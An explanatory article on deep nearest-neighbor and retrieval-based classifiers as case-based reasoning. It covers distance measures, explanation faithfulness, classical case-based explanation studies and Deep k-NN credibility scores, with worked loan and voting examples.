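# Deep Nearest-Neighbor and Retrieval-Based Classifiers as Case-Based Reasoning

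## Deciding by comparison with stored cases

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Most classifiers learn a formula from labeled examples and don't use the examples after training. A nearest-neighbor classifier keeps the examples. Given a new input, it finds the most similar stored examples and uses their labels to choose a class. Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges described the method in 1951. People now also use it to explain classifications, because they can look at the examples that determined a label.

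Modern versions use a neural network to measure similarity. They are a form of case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem using the known solutions of similar old ones. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) list case-based reasoning among ten main challenges in building models that people can understand. They note that people already reason this way, as when an ornithologist identifies a bird by comparing its markings with those of known species. In what follows, a case is one stored training example with its label, and a memory is the collection of cases that a classifier searches.

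### The nearest-neighbor rule

*k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (Cunningham and Delany, 2020) splits the k-nearest-neighbor (k-NN) rule into two stages. The first finds the k stored cases closest to the input, and the second uses their labels to choose a class. Suppose a lender describes each past loan by the borrower's salary and the amount lent, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and records whether the borrower repaid. A new applicant has a salary of 0.5 and wants to borrow 0.5. The memory holds five invented cases.

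| Case | Salary | Amount | Outcome | Distance from applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | defaulted | 0.10 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | repaid | 0.30 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | repaid | 0.40 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.9 | defaulted | 0.57 |
| E | 0.0 | 1.0 | defaulted | 0.71 |

With k = 1, the classifier uses only case A and predicts default. With k = 3, it predicts repayment because B and C outvote A. With k = 5, it predicts default again, by three votes to two.

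A plain majority vote counts A, at a distance of 0.10, the same as C, which is four times as far away. Many versions therefore give each neighbor a vote weight, a number that sets how much its label counts. Cunningham and Delany give two common formulas. One uses the inverse of the distance, 1/d. For k = 3 this gives A a weight of 10, B 3.3 and C 2.5, so default wins by 10 to 5.8. The other uses an exponential, e^(−d), which falls off more gently at these distances. It gives A a weight of 0.90, B 0.74 and C 0.67, so repayment wins by 1.41 to 0.90. Because the choice of formula can reverse the output, a lender who shows the applicant A, B and C without their weights leaves out part of the reason for the decision.

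Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, as the number of cases grows without limit, the one-neighbor version of the rule errs at most twice as often as the best possible classifier. This guarantee does not cover the finite memories used in practice. Cunningham and Delany also stress that every feature contributes to the distance, even if it has no bearing on the class. If the lender added shoe size as a third column, it would count as much as salary. Adding features also tends to make all cases about equally similar, which makes the ranking of neighbors less informative.

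### Measuring distance between embeddings

The problem is acute for images and text. A photograph consists of many thousands of pixel values, none of which means anything alone, and a slightly darker copy can be far from the original. "Deep" nearest-neighbor methods therefore transform inputs before comparing them. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) describes a neural network as a chain of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers. These lists become more abstract with each layer, until a simple linear function can separate the classes. The layers up to some chosen point form an encoder, a network that maps an input to a vector called its embedding. A deep k-NN classifier runs every training example through the encoder once and stores the embeddings with their labels. To classify a new input, it computes the input's embedding,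 finds the nearest stored embeddings and counts their labels as votes.

Two measures of nearness dominate. For embeddings u and v, the Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance:

d(u, v) = √( Σᵢ (uᵢ − vᵢ)² )

The cosine distance ignores the lengths of the vectors and compares only their directions:

d(u, v) = 1 − (Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ) / ( √(Σᵢ uᵢ²) · √(Σᵢ vᵢ²) )

Euclidean and cosine distance can give different nearest cases. Take an input at (1, 1) and two cases at (1, 0) and (3, 3). The case at (1, 0) is closer by Euclidean distance (1 versus 2.83), but (3, 3) is closer by cosine distance (0 versus 0.29) because it points in the same direction as the input. If the system first rescales every embedding to length one, both distances rank the neighbors in the same order, because the squared Euclidean distance is then exactly twice the cosine distance.

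An encoder followed by Euclidean distance is a learned measure of similarity. Rudin and colleagues point out that training a special distance function for the raw inputs is mathematically equivalent to training a mapping φ under which ordinary distance works well, because one can define d(x₁, x₂) as the distance between φ(x₁) and φ(x₂). A deep k-NN classifier therefore learns only how to compare cases, and the vote is simple enough to do by hand.

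The accuracy of the vote also depends on the quality of the comparison. *GraphNNK* (2026) compares a neighbor-based classifier with a trained linear layer on graphs (networks of nodes and links), using embeddings learned by the same kind of neural network. With embeddings from the end of training, the neighbor-based classifier generally did worse than the linear layer, which suggests that it depends heavily on a stable and well-organized embedding space.

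### The case-based reasoning cycle

Case-based reasoning began as a theory of problem solving in general, and classification is one of its simplest uses. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, give the example of a physician whose patient brings to mind another, treated two weeks earlier with similar important symptoms, and who draws on the earlier diagnosis and treatment. They divided this kind of reasoning into four steps, which *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (2025) still presents as the canonical cycle:

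1. Retrieve the past case or cases most similar to the new problem.
2. Reuse what they contain to propose a solution.
3. Revise the proposal: test it, and repair it if it fails.
4. Retain whatever in the episode may be useful later.

A k-NN classifier performs the retrieve step in full but does little reuse. It copies or tallies labels, which Aamodt and Plaza call "a trivial type of reuse" because it ignores the differences between the old case and the new one. A loan officer who remembered case A might ask whether it matters that the new applicant wants a slightly smaller sum. The classifier uses that difference only to compute the distance of 0.10.

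The k-NN rule has no revise step. It chooses among the labels in its memory and cannot adapt one to fit new circumstances. It also does not test its answer, though Aamodt and Plaza note that even in full case-based systems the test usually happens outside the program, and that the outcome of a medical treatment may take months to appear. For the retain step, a basic k-NN classifier stores its training set once and never adds the inputs it classifies, which come without true labels. A person who later learns the true label can add the case to the memory without retraining anything. Campillo-Gimenez and colleagues (2013), in *K-Nearest Neighbour algorithm coupled with logistic regression in medical case-based reasoning systems*, used k-NN to predict which kidney patients in Brittany would reach the transplant waiting list. They likewise presented it as a method for the retrieve and reuse steps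 only.

Aamodt and Plaza would have hesitated to call such a classifier a typical case-based reasoner. In their account, a typical case has rich contents and some internal structure, and a typical system also uses general knowledge of its field. A method that stores only lists of feature values with class labels lacks all of these, so it needs many examples to make up for the missing knowledge. An encoder supplies some of that knowledge, as weights that people cannot read.

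By contrast, *Memento* (2025) describes an agent built on a language model that goes through the whole case-based reasoning cycle. At each step the agent retrieves a past episode from its memory, and the language model reuses and revises it to choose an action. The agent then stores the situation, the action and the reward from the environment as a new case. The language model's weights never change, so any improvement comes from the growing memory.

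### What the retrieved cases do

Systems that show users similar cases can look alike but compute their outputs differently. A retrieval-based classifier computes its output from the cases. k-NN is the simplest example, and the classifier in *GraphNNK* is another. It identifies which training examples contribute to a prediction and how much weight each has, and the rest have zero weight.

In other systems, a neural network computes the output by itself and a separate program then looks up cases to explain it. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) surveys these pairings, known as twin-systems, which usually find the cases by k-NN search. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) describes one for handwritten digits in the Kannada script. An image-recognition network classifies the digit, and a k-NN module then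 retrieves training images from the predicted class. Because the search is restricted to that class, every image shown carries the predicted label, even if many examples of other digits lie closer to the input. A viewer could easily miss that the agreement among the neighbors is therefore no evidence that the prediction is right.

In a third group of systems, the stored cases supply part of the output. Some language models blend their own next-word probabilities with probabilities derived from stored contexts. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) describes retrieval-augmented generation as a language model paired with a retrieval index. The model receives passages found by a search, and its answer depends on both those passages and what it learned in training.

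Deleting a case can change the prediction when a system decides by comparing cases. In the loan example, with three neighbors and inverse-distance weights, the prediction was default. If case A is removed, D becomes the third neighbor with a weight of 1.8, and the prediction changes to repayment, by 5.8 to 1.8. In a twin-system, deleting a case from memory changes the explanation the user sees but not the network's output. The network did learn from its training examples, but the influence of each one is spread through its weights, and estimating that influence requires methods other than a neighbor search. Where cases supply only part of the output, the effect of a deletion depends on how much the system relies on retrieval.

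### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities of explanations that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. A text generator trained to imitate human explanations and attached to a classifier may produce highly plausible explanations with no guarantee that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst outcome when a judge relies on it to weigh a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

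They also warn against measuring faithfulness by asking people or by checking whether explanations help people do a task. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighting would be unrelated to how the model worked.

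An explanation by design consists of the same steps that computed the output, while a post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure that runs afterward. Rudin and colleagues favor models that need no separate procedure, arguing that explaining an opaque model can give a misleading or false picture of it. Papernot and McDaniel call their own neighbor-based method "more interpretable by design" because the neighbors themselves serve as explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other. They cite attention, the mechanism by which language models weight the words of their input. Some researchers took attention weights for an explanation by design until later work cast doubt on this. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness measured by degree, since nearly any explanation simplifies and so will fail somewhere.

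*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) keeps this distinction, with the same definitions and graded view, and adds that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. One such check is to scramble the model's weights and see whether the explanation changes. A post-hoc search that compares raw pixels fails this check because, apart from any filter on the predicted class, it returns the same neighbors whatever the weights are. Poché and colleagues report a similar criticism, that distances between raw inputs give some information about the data but little about the model. Searching among the network's own embeddings ties the neighbors more closely to the model, although the network still computes its output without using the neighbors.

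### Two questions about any retrieved case

The cases displayed with a k-NN classifier's output determine that output, provided the display includes every neighbor that voted, with its weight. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) states this strongly, describing the predictions as "fully determined by the nearest training samples", with no approximation in between. In a twin-system, the displayed cases do not determine the output, so what matters is how closely the search tracks what the network did.

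Even for plain k-NN, the literature disagrees about whether people can tell from the retrieved cases why they counted as similar. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* holds that the similarity measure makes each feature's influence directly observable. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) objects that the reasoning by distance is easy to follow but the features that mattered most are not easy to identify. It proposes comparing the nearest cases of the predicted class with the nearest cases of the opposing class, and attributing the prediction to the features on which the two groups differ most. Both positions are reasonable for a table of named columns. In the loan example, anyone can see that the applicant differs from B only in salary and from C only in the amount. With two hundred columns, the same information would be available, but few people could take it in.

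The coordinates of an encoder's embedding have no names, so a person can inspect the neighbors' votes but not the reason the neighbors matched. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round, where a person may conclude that the color made them similar when the model had responded to the shape. For this reason, Rudin and colleagues separate feature extraction from prediction. They accept that nobody may be able to follow the whole path from an image to its features, but suggest that a person may still be able to verify by eye that the model has picked out a particular concept. That check requires a system that displays its concepts, whereas a k-NN classifier over ordinary embeddings displays only the neighbors, and the viewer has to guess what they have in common.

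## How classical case-based reasoning systems explained their answers

Before encoders, case-based systems stored each case as a short list of named attributes, such as a patient's age or a borrower's salary. To explain an answer, they usually showed the user the most similar past case. Donal Doyle's doctoral thesis, *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*, gives two reasons for this. The system had worked from that case, and people generally find a real past problem easy to understand. Nugent and Cunningham (2005) quote David Leake's 1996 argument that neural networks cannot explain their decisions and rule-based programs can only cite rules that the user may not understand or accept, while a case-based system can show an actual precedent.

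This practice assumes that the case the system relied on is also the one that will help the user most. Researchers began to doubt this in the early 2000s.

### Five goals for an explanation

An explanation that is good for one user may be useless to another who wants to know something else. In 2005 Sørmo, Cassens and Aamodt proposed five goals that an explanation can serve, and Cummins and Bridge adopted their list in *KLEOR* (2006). Cassens and Aamodt returned to it with Kofod-Petersen in *Explanatory Capabilities in the CREEK Knowledge-Intensive Case-Based Reasoner* (2008). CREEK is a case-based system that they used on hospital wards to recognize the kind of situation under way.

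- **Transparency** means explaining how the system reached its answer. CREEK draws the links between the new situation and the stored one, such as a nurse who took part in both.
- **Justification** means explaining why the answer is a good one. CREEK matched a situation at 10:40 with one at 10:02, and a user who doubts the match can see that it scored the two times as 95% similar.
- **Relevance** means explaining why the system's strategy makes sense, for instance why it asks a particular question. McSherry (2005) describes a product recommender that explains each question by how well the answer would separate the competing cases.
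- **Conceptualization** means explaining the system's terms. A CREEK user who does not recognize the code SPL8 can look it up and find that it stands for a particular nurse.
- **Learning** means teaching the user about the field, which matters most in tutoring.

A transparent explanation describes how the system reached its answer, so it must be faithful to what the system did. A justification only has to give good reasons for the answer, even if the system didn't use them. Kofod-Petersen and colleagues often prefer justification because a bare trace of the reasoning may not be enough for the user and can even be counterproductive. Cummins and Bridge also chose justification, to increase the user's confidence in the system and its conclusions, which is risky when a conclusion is wrong.

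### Cases against rules

Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey published an early test of case-based explanation in 2003. Gates and Leake, in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, believe it was the first study of past cases as explanations to use human subjects. The study had 37 participants and compared how convincing a system's predictions of blood-alcohol levels were with no explanation, with the case behind the prediction, and with a rule. The cases were more convincing than the rules. Nugent and Cunningham take this as support for the claim that cases convince people more than rules do "in some domains".

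Blood alcohol suits case-based reasoning because it depends on a few physical quantities, so two people of similar weight who have eaten and drunk similar amounts should have similar readings. Dodge, in *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, objects that people seem to dislike case-based explanations. Leake (2022), in *Case-Based Explanation*, traces the objection largely to an experiment by Binns and colleagues on car insurance and loans. In one scenario, a company explained why a driver did not qualify for a cheaper rate by describing Claire, a similar customer who had an accident the following year. Participants rated such explanations less appropriate and less fair than some alternatives, mainly when they could compare several styles of explanation.

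Leake replies that accidents are partly a matter of chance, so one driver's crash is weak evidence about a similar driver. On this view, cases explain well only where similar problems have similar outcomes. The reply fits the insurance scenario, but less clearly the loan scenario, where participants also thought the outcome less deserved when a case explained it.

The 2003 study measured plausibility, so it did not show that participants understood the system or could spot its mistakes. Few other studies from the period provide that evidence. Gates and Leake categorized sixteen projects on explanation in case-based systems and found that only five had tested their explanations on people. Two of the five came from the same group and used the same blood-alcohol domain, with 37 and 12 participants.

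### The most convincing case

Cummins and Bridge illustrate why the nearest case may not be the best explanation by imagining a friend in a bar who tells you that you are too drunk to drive. She could mention someone exactly like you who recently failed a breath test. If she knows of no such person, her best example is someone of your sex and weight who had eaten as little as you and drunk less, but was still over the limit. You would expect that person to be safer to drive than you, so the example is hard to dismiss. Someone who had drunk slightly more than you might be more like you overall, but you could answer that you had drunk less.

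The same thing happens in the loan example. Suppose the lender uses k = 1 and predicts default because of case A, who had the applicant's salary of 0.5 and borrowed 0.6. The applicant wants to borrow only 0.5 and can object that this loan is safer. Now add an invented case F, who earned 0.7, borrowed 0.4 and defaulted. F is more than twice as far from the applicant as A (0.22 against 0.10), but is a better case for justifying the prediction, because F had a higher salary and a smaller loan than the applicant and still defaulted. Doyle's thesis calls this an *a fortiori* argument, one that applies with even greater force to the person in question.

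F lies between the applicant and the decision boundary, the dividing line where the predicted class changes from default to repayment. In 2004 Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Explanation oriented retrieval*, proposed choosing explanation cases from this region. Their method first predicts a class in the usual way. It then searches the memory again, this time ranking each case X by its "explanation utility" for the input Q:

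U(X, Q) = Σₐ wₐ · uₐ(X, Q) / Σₐ wₐ  if X has the predicted class, and 0 otherwise

Here wₐ is the weight of attribute a, and uₐ is a score for how well X's value on that attribute supports the prediction. An expert helps draw the curve for each uₐ. If the system predicts that a drinker is over the limit, past cases of people who drank less than this person score high, and cases of people who drank more score low. For the opposite prediction, the curve is reversed. Scores also decline as a case's value gets further from this person's, so that the system does not pick an extreme example. In the bronchiolitis work described below, the experts wanted the score for a child's age to fall off especially fast.

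Cummins and Bridge report that an expert preferred this method's cases to nearest neighbors in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the nearest neighbor was identical to the input. This fits the bar example, where an identical precedent would also have been convincing, but one person's nine judgments are weak evidence. The method also takes work because it needs a curve for every attribute in every class. A blood-alcohol system with five attributes and two classes needs ten. KLEOR, the method of Cummins and Bridge, avoids the curves by finding boundary cases with the classifier's ordinary similarity measure.

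### A trial in an emergency department

Doyle built these ideas into a tool for bronchiolitis, a viral infection of young children, and doctors tried it at Kern Medical Center. The tool compared each child with earlier patients on nine clinical features, including response to treatment, and predicted whether the child should be admitted. It then printed three things: an explanation case, a short text comparing that case with the patient, and a statement of its confidence.

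A sample printout recommends admission. Its explanation case is an older child who responded better to treatment "but was still admitted to hospital". The text then lists points against the comparison. Before treatment, the patient was healthier than the older child on two measures, with more oxygen in the blood and less severe retractions (the pulling in of the chest with each breath). According to the text, the patient also had a lower heart rate, but the table above it gives 129 for both children, perhaps because of rounding. Users can notice this mismatch only because the table shows the attributes.

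Walsh and Cunningham (2006), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, conclude that explanations of this type made the tool more useful to practitioners. Walsh, Doyle and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of the Evaluations of a Case-Based Reasoning Decision Support Tool*, report more mixed findings. They tested whether a couple of specialists could stand in for ordinary users when developers evaluate such a tool. Twelve clinicians rated the printouts for 109 children, and two pediatric emergency physicians who had published on bronchiolitis rated the same printouts using the records. The clinicians saw each printout only on their next shift, so that it could not affect the child's care, which means the study cannot show whether the explanations would have improved decisions.

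The researchers measured agreement with the kappa statistic, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Raters | Predicted admission or discharge | Explanation case | Supporting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians and expert 1 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Clinicians and expert 2 | 0.53 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 0.56 | −0.01 | −0.04 |

The raters agreed moderately about the predictions and much less about whether the explanations were useful. The two experts agreed on whether a given case was useful no more often than chance would predict. A low kappa doesn't mean that the explanation cases were bad, and the clinicians consistently rated the tool higher than the experts did. But using a single utility curve per attribute assumes that the same cases convince everyone, and these ratings give little support for that assumption.

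Gates and Leake describe an evaluation of the tool by 106 domain experts, but that number probably refers to patients, since Walsh and colleagues had 14 raters and 109 patients.

### When the case shown is not the case used

In the loan example with F added, the lender predicts default because of A but shows F to the applicant. F is a good argument for the prediction but had no part in producing it, so deleting F would leave the prediction unchanged.

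Cummins and Bridge acknowledge this problem. They hold that an explanation should in general be faithful to the reasoning behind a decision, but that designers may sometimes trade faithfulness for intelligibility. They call the loss minor and add that people found the explanations quite convincing. The second point doesn't help their case, because it concerns how plausible the explanations are rather than how faithful.

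Leake offers a better defense by distinguishing trust in an answer from trust in a system, which need different evidence. A case can support an answer without being connected to the system's reasoning. For example, if drinking more never lowers blood alcohol, then someone who drank less than you and failed the test is evidence that you would fail too, no matter what algorithm made the prediction. To support trust in the system, the cases must reflect how it decides. So F may help an applicant judge whether default is a reasonable forecast, but an auditor checking how the lender treats applicants needs to see A.

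F is less useful if the prediction is wrong. Explanation utility is zero for every case outside the predicted class, so the search finds only cases that support the prediction. The search is also prone to picking bad data because, as Cummins and Bridge warn, cases with wrong labels or values tend to lie at the fringes of their class, where these methods search. If a clerk had recorded F as a defaulter by mistake, the search would still choose F as the most persuasive case.

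Showing a single case also hides how close the vote was. Cummins and Bridge give an example in which two neighbors, each 0.4 similar to the drinker, vote "over the limit" and a third, 0.75 similar, votes "under", so "over" wins by 0.80 to 0.75. They consider it at least misleading to hide such uncertainty in an explanation, and dangerous in some domains. *The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right* (Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle, 2005) offers one remedy. As Gates and Leake describe it, the system showed a confidence value with the explanation case. When confidence fell below a threshold, it added a case from the opposite class and text on how the feature values in both cases affected the classification. The displayed cases are still not necessarily the ones that voted, but the user has a chance to disagree.

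### A similarity measure that people could read

Even when the displayed case was not the one used, users could often inspect the rule that measured similarity. Cummins and Bridge give a standard form:

Sim(X, Q) = Σₐ wₐ · simₐ(X, Q) / Σₐ wₐ

For a numeric attribute, such as units of alcohol, simₐ is 1 minus the difference between the two values divided by the attribute's full range. For a categorical attribute, it is 1 if the values match and 0 otherwise. A designer can refine this when the categories have an order. If meals are ranked none, snack, lunch and full, "none" and "snack" are one step apart on a three-step scale, so their similarity is 2/3.

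Two drinkers of the same sex might have similarities of 0.8 on body weight, 0.9 on time spent drinking, 0.95 on units of alcohol and 2/3 on food. If all five features count equally, their overall similarity is 0.86. If the designer triples the weighting of units, it rises to 0.89, and anyone can see that units now make up three sevenths of the total weighting. A toxicologist who thinks food matters more can tell the designer, who can change that one number.

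This kind of openness makes errors easier to find. CREEK's 95% score for 10:02 and 10:40 uses a range of times from 9:50 to 16:10. Kofod-Petersen and colleagues note that CREEK stored the times as plain integers, so 9:50 became 950 and 16:10 became 1610, which they considered good enough for matching. The formula above gives 94% on those integers and 90% in real minutes, where the gap is 38 out of 380. The error is small here, but a reader can find it by hand. *Explaining CBR Systems Through Retrieval and Similarity Measure Visualizations* (2022) extends this idea by using charts of retrieval and similarity to help developers and domain experts check a system's behavior.

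Readable weights had limits even in classical systems. Cummins and Bridge watched an expert struggle to judge cases with 14 attributes, and some domains have thousands of attributes. Dodge's criticism that distances are only weakly linked to meaning also applies to hand-built measures, since a designer can leave out an attribute that matters.

Encoders made retrieval possible for photographs and free text, which come without a list of attributes, but they replaced named attributes with unnamed coordinates. A toxicologist, for example, cannot dispute the weight of a coordinate without knowing what it represents. This loss affects *a fortiori* arguments most. A system can still use distances between embeddings to find a case near the boundary, but it cannot explain that this person drank less or that this child was older. Without that explanation, a user who sees two similar photographs cannot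 tell which is the stronger example of its class.

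## Neighbor evidence at every layer of a network

Every layer of a network produces its own embedding of the input, but most deep k-NN classifiers search only one of them, usually near the end. Papernot and McDaniel's Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN) finds the nearest training cases at every layer and checks whether their labels match the prediction. The training data support the prediction if the labels match at every layer, and the prediction deserves less trust if they match only at some.

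### The algorithm

DkNN takes a network that has already finished training and changes only how it makes predictions. Someone first runs every training case through the network and stores the output of every layer, which gives one memory per layer. They also set aside some labeled examples that played no part in training, known as the calibration set. For a new input x, the algorithm then follows five steps:

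1. Run x through the network and record the output of each layer λ.
2. At each layer, find the k training cases with the closest outputs by cosine distance, and collect their labels in a list Ω_λ.
3. For each class j, count the neighbors at all layers whose label is not j. This count is the nonconformity score:

   α(x, j) = Σ_λ |{i ∈ Ω_λ : i ≠ j}|

4. Compare the count with A, the scores of the calibration examples, each computed for its true label. The p-value of class j is the share of calibration examples that had at least as many disagreeing neighbors:

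   p_j(x) = |{α ∈ A : α ≥ α(x, j)}| / |A|

5. Predict the class with the largest p-value. That p-value is the prediction's credibility, and 1 minus the second-largest p-value is its confidence.

Early layers can have tens of thousands of outputs, which makes an exact search slow. Papernot and McDaniel therefore used locality-sensitive hashing, which narrows the search to cases likely to be close. This is faster but can miss a true neighbor.

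Suppose a network has three layers, k is 5, and the possible classes are A, B and C.

| Layer | Neighbors' labels | Not A | Not B | Not C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A A B B C | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | A A A B B | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | A A A A B | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | | 6 | 10 | 14 |

Suppose also that ten calibration examples have scores of 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9 and 11. Four of these are at least 6, so the p-value of A is 0.4. Only one is at least 10, so the p-value of B is 0.1. None reaches 14, so the p-value of C is 0. DkNN predicts A with a credibility of 0.4 and a confidence of 0.9.

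A class with fewer disagreeing neighbors never has a lower p-value. Unless p-values tie, DkNN therefore predicts the class with the most votes over all layers, which here is A with 9 of 15. It uses the calibration set only to measure how unusual that count is compared with the counts for examples whose labels are known.

### What credibility and confidence measure

The two scores come from conformal prediction, a statistical method for attaching error guarantees to predictions. Gammerman and Vovk explain in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning* (2008) why a user needs both. High confidence means every label except the predicted one fits badly. Low credibility means even the predicted label fits badly, as when a classifier trained on digits receives a letter. In one of their examples, a classifier of a different type mistook a handwritten 6 for a 4 with 98.9% confidence. The prediction's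 credibility was only 1.4%, because none of the ten digits fitted the image well.

A credibility of 0.4 means that four in ten calibration examples had at least as much disagreement among their neighbors as the new input did, not that the prediction has a 40% chance of being right. If new inputs come from the same source as the calibration examples, at most about 5% of them will have a credibility of 0.05 or less. A user who treats such predictions as suspect knows roughly how many false alarms to expect.

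Strictly, this guarantee requires the p-value to count the new input along with the examples it is compared with, which Gammerman and Vovk's formula does but Papernot and McDaniel's does not. Counting the new input would change the credibility in the worked example from 4/10 to 5/11, or 0.45, and the confidence from 0.9 to 0.82. With 750 calibration examples, it would change the p-values by less than 0.002.

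Calibration also accounts for the dependence between votes from different layers. Each layer computes its output from the one before, so neighboring layers tend to retrieve similar cases, and 15 votes are not 15 independent pieces of evidence. The calibration examples' scores contain the same overlap, so comparing a new input's score with theirs is still fair.

### Results in 2018 and afterward

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers photographed from the street (SVHN) and 43 types of traffic signs (GTSRB). They chose k = 75 and held out 750 test images for calibration (850 for GTSRB). DkNN was about as accurate as the network alone.

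| Dataset | Network alone | DkNN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| SVHN | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| GTSRB | 93.4% | 93.6% |

They then gave the classifiers inputs unlike their training data. For comparison, they used the softmax probability, the number between 0 and 1 that an ordinary network outputs for its chosen class. People often read this number as the network's certainty.

| Training data | Foreign inputs | Mean softmax probability | Mean credibility |
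|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters A to J in computer fonts (NotMNIST) | 33% | 6% |
| MNIST | Digits rotated by 45° | 31% | 9% |
| SVHN | Photographs of objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 52% | 15% |
| SVHN | House numbers rotated by 45° | 33% | 18% |

Credibility was lower in every row, as it should be for inputs that the training data provide little evidence about. But the two columns use different scales. *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* (2016) explains that valid p-values for true labels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they average about one half even on ordinary inputs. Softmax probabilities on ordinary test images were almost always above 80%. Both scores therefore fell sharply on foreign inputs, and the gap between 6% and 33% does not by itself show that credibility detects them better. A fairer test would measure how well each score separates foreign inputs from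 ordinary ones.

Papernot and McDaniel also reported that DkNN resisted adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to cause an error. But Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, found it less resistant under stronger tests. In their reimplementation, DkNN was 98.8% accurate on MNIST, compared with 99.2% for the network alone, and its credibility on ordinary digits averaged 66%.

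Later researchers disagreed about how much earlier layers help detect out-of-distribution inputs. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that certain hidden layers do better than the final one, though the benefit depends on how the inputs differ from the training data. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) studied models that classify images without training on the classes involved. It found that single intermediate layers gave small and inconsistent gains at best, and then tested combinations of layers.

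Storing and searching every layer also takes a lot of memory and computation, and some successors search only one. One of these is CONFINE (Huang and colleagues, 2025). *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (Vellore and Jha, 2026) extends it to the text classifiers BERT and RoBERTa in a method called CONFIDE, which also searches a single layer. CONFIDE replaces label counts with the average distance to the k nearest cases with the candidate label, divided by the average distance to the k nearest cases with other labels. Gammerman and Vovk described nearly the same ratio in 2008. Vellore and Jha tune the choice of layer, and on their two smallest models the best results often came from the middle of the network.

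With the smallest model, CONFIDE raised accuracy from 81.2% to 85.7% on judging whether two questions mean the same thing. With a larger model, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 43.0% on a reading-comprehension task.

Vellore and Jha also show that a guarantee that holds on average can fail for one class. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the smallest model answered "true" to 906 of the 1,237 questions whose answer was "false". The overall statistics looked valid because better-than-required results on the "true" questions offset the results on the "false" ones. Computing each class's p-values only from calibration examples of that class reduced the problem but did not remove it.

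### Where the labels begin to disagree

A pooled score does not show the order in which the neighbors' labels changed. Suppose the three layers in the worked example had instead retrieved AAAAA, AAAAB and BBBBB. The count of neighbors that are not A is again 6, so DkNN still predicts A with a credibility of 0.4. The count for B is 9, which gives a confidence of 0.8. In the original example, support for A grew from two neighbors to four. Here nearly all the neighbors are A until the last layer, where all five are B. A classifier that searched only the last layer would predict B, with no sign that the earlier layers disagreed.

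Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, built k-NN classifiers with k = 30 at the input, hidden layers and output of several image classifiers. They define an example's prediction depth as the earliest layer from which onward every k-NN classifier agrees with the network's final output. Prediction depth was lower for typical images of a class than for confusing or mislabeled ones. Predictions with lower depth were more often correct, and networks trained on different random parts of the data were more likely to agree on them.

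A network's prediction can settle early and still be wrong. Images of birds in flight against a blue sky tended to be classified early as airplanes when the network had not trained on them. Prediction depth is therefore a better guide to how consistently networks will classify an image than to whether they will be right.

In another experiment, Baldock and colleagues replaced 40% of the training labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones. Through the earlier layers, the k-NN classifiers placed more and more of the relabeled images in their original, correct classes. In later layers, they mostly predicted the random labels instead. Someone looking only at the last layer's neighbors could not tell that the network had first grouped these images correctly.

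*Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova, 2025) presents a tool for looking for such changes. For any image, it shows the nearest training images at each layer, with their labels and distances. The network classified one test airplane, photographed directly from the side, as a ship. Its airplane neighbors in the early layers mostly showed planes at an oblique angle, and Meng and colleagues suggest that the direct side view had hidden the wings. In other images, the network seemed to have mistaken an airplane's trail for a bird's neck or leg. The researchers describe these explanations as starting points that need further testing.

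### Scoring words by neighbor agreement

Neighbors can also help identify which parts of an input mattered. A common way to score a word's importance is to delete it and measure how far the network's softmax probability falls. This works poorly when the probability is unreliable, and networks can be highly confident about meaningless text. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) also deletes words but measures the fall in conformity, the share of neighbors across all layers that have the predicted label. If the input in the worked example were a sentence, its conformity would be 9/15, or 0.6. If deleting one word left only six of the 15 neighbors labeled A, conformity would fall to 0.4 and the word would score 0.2.

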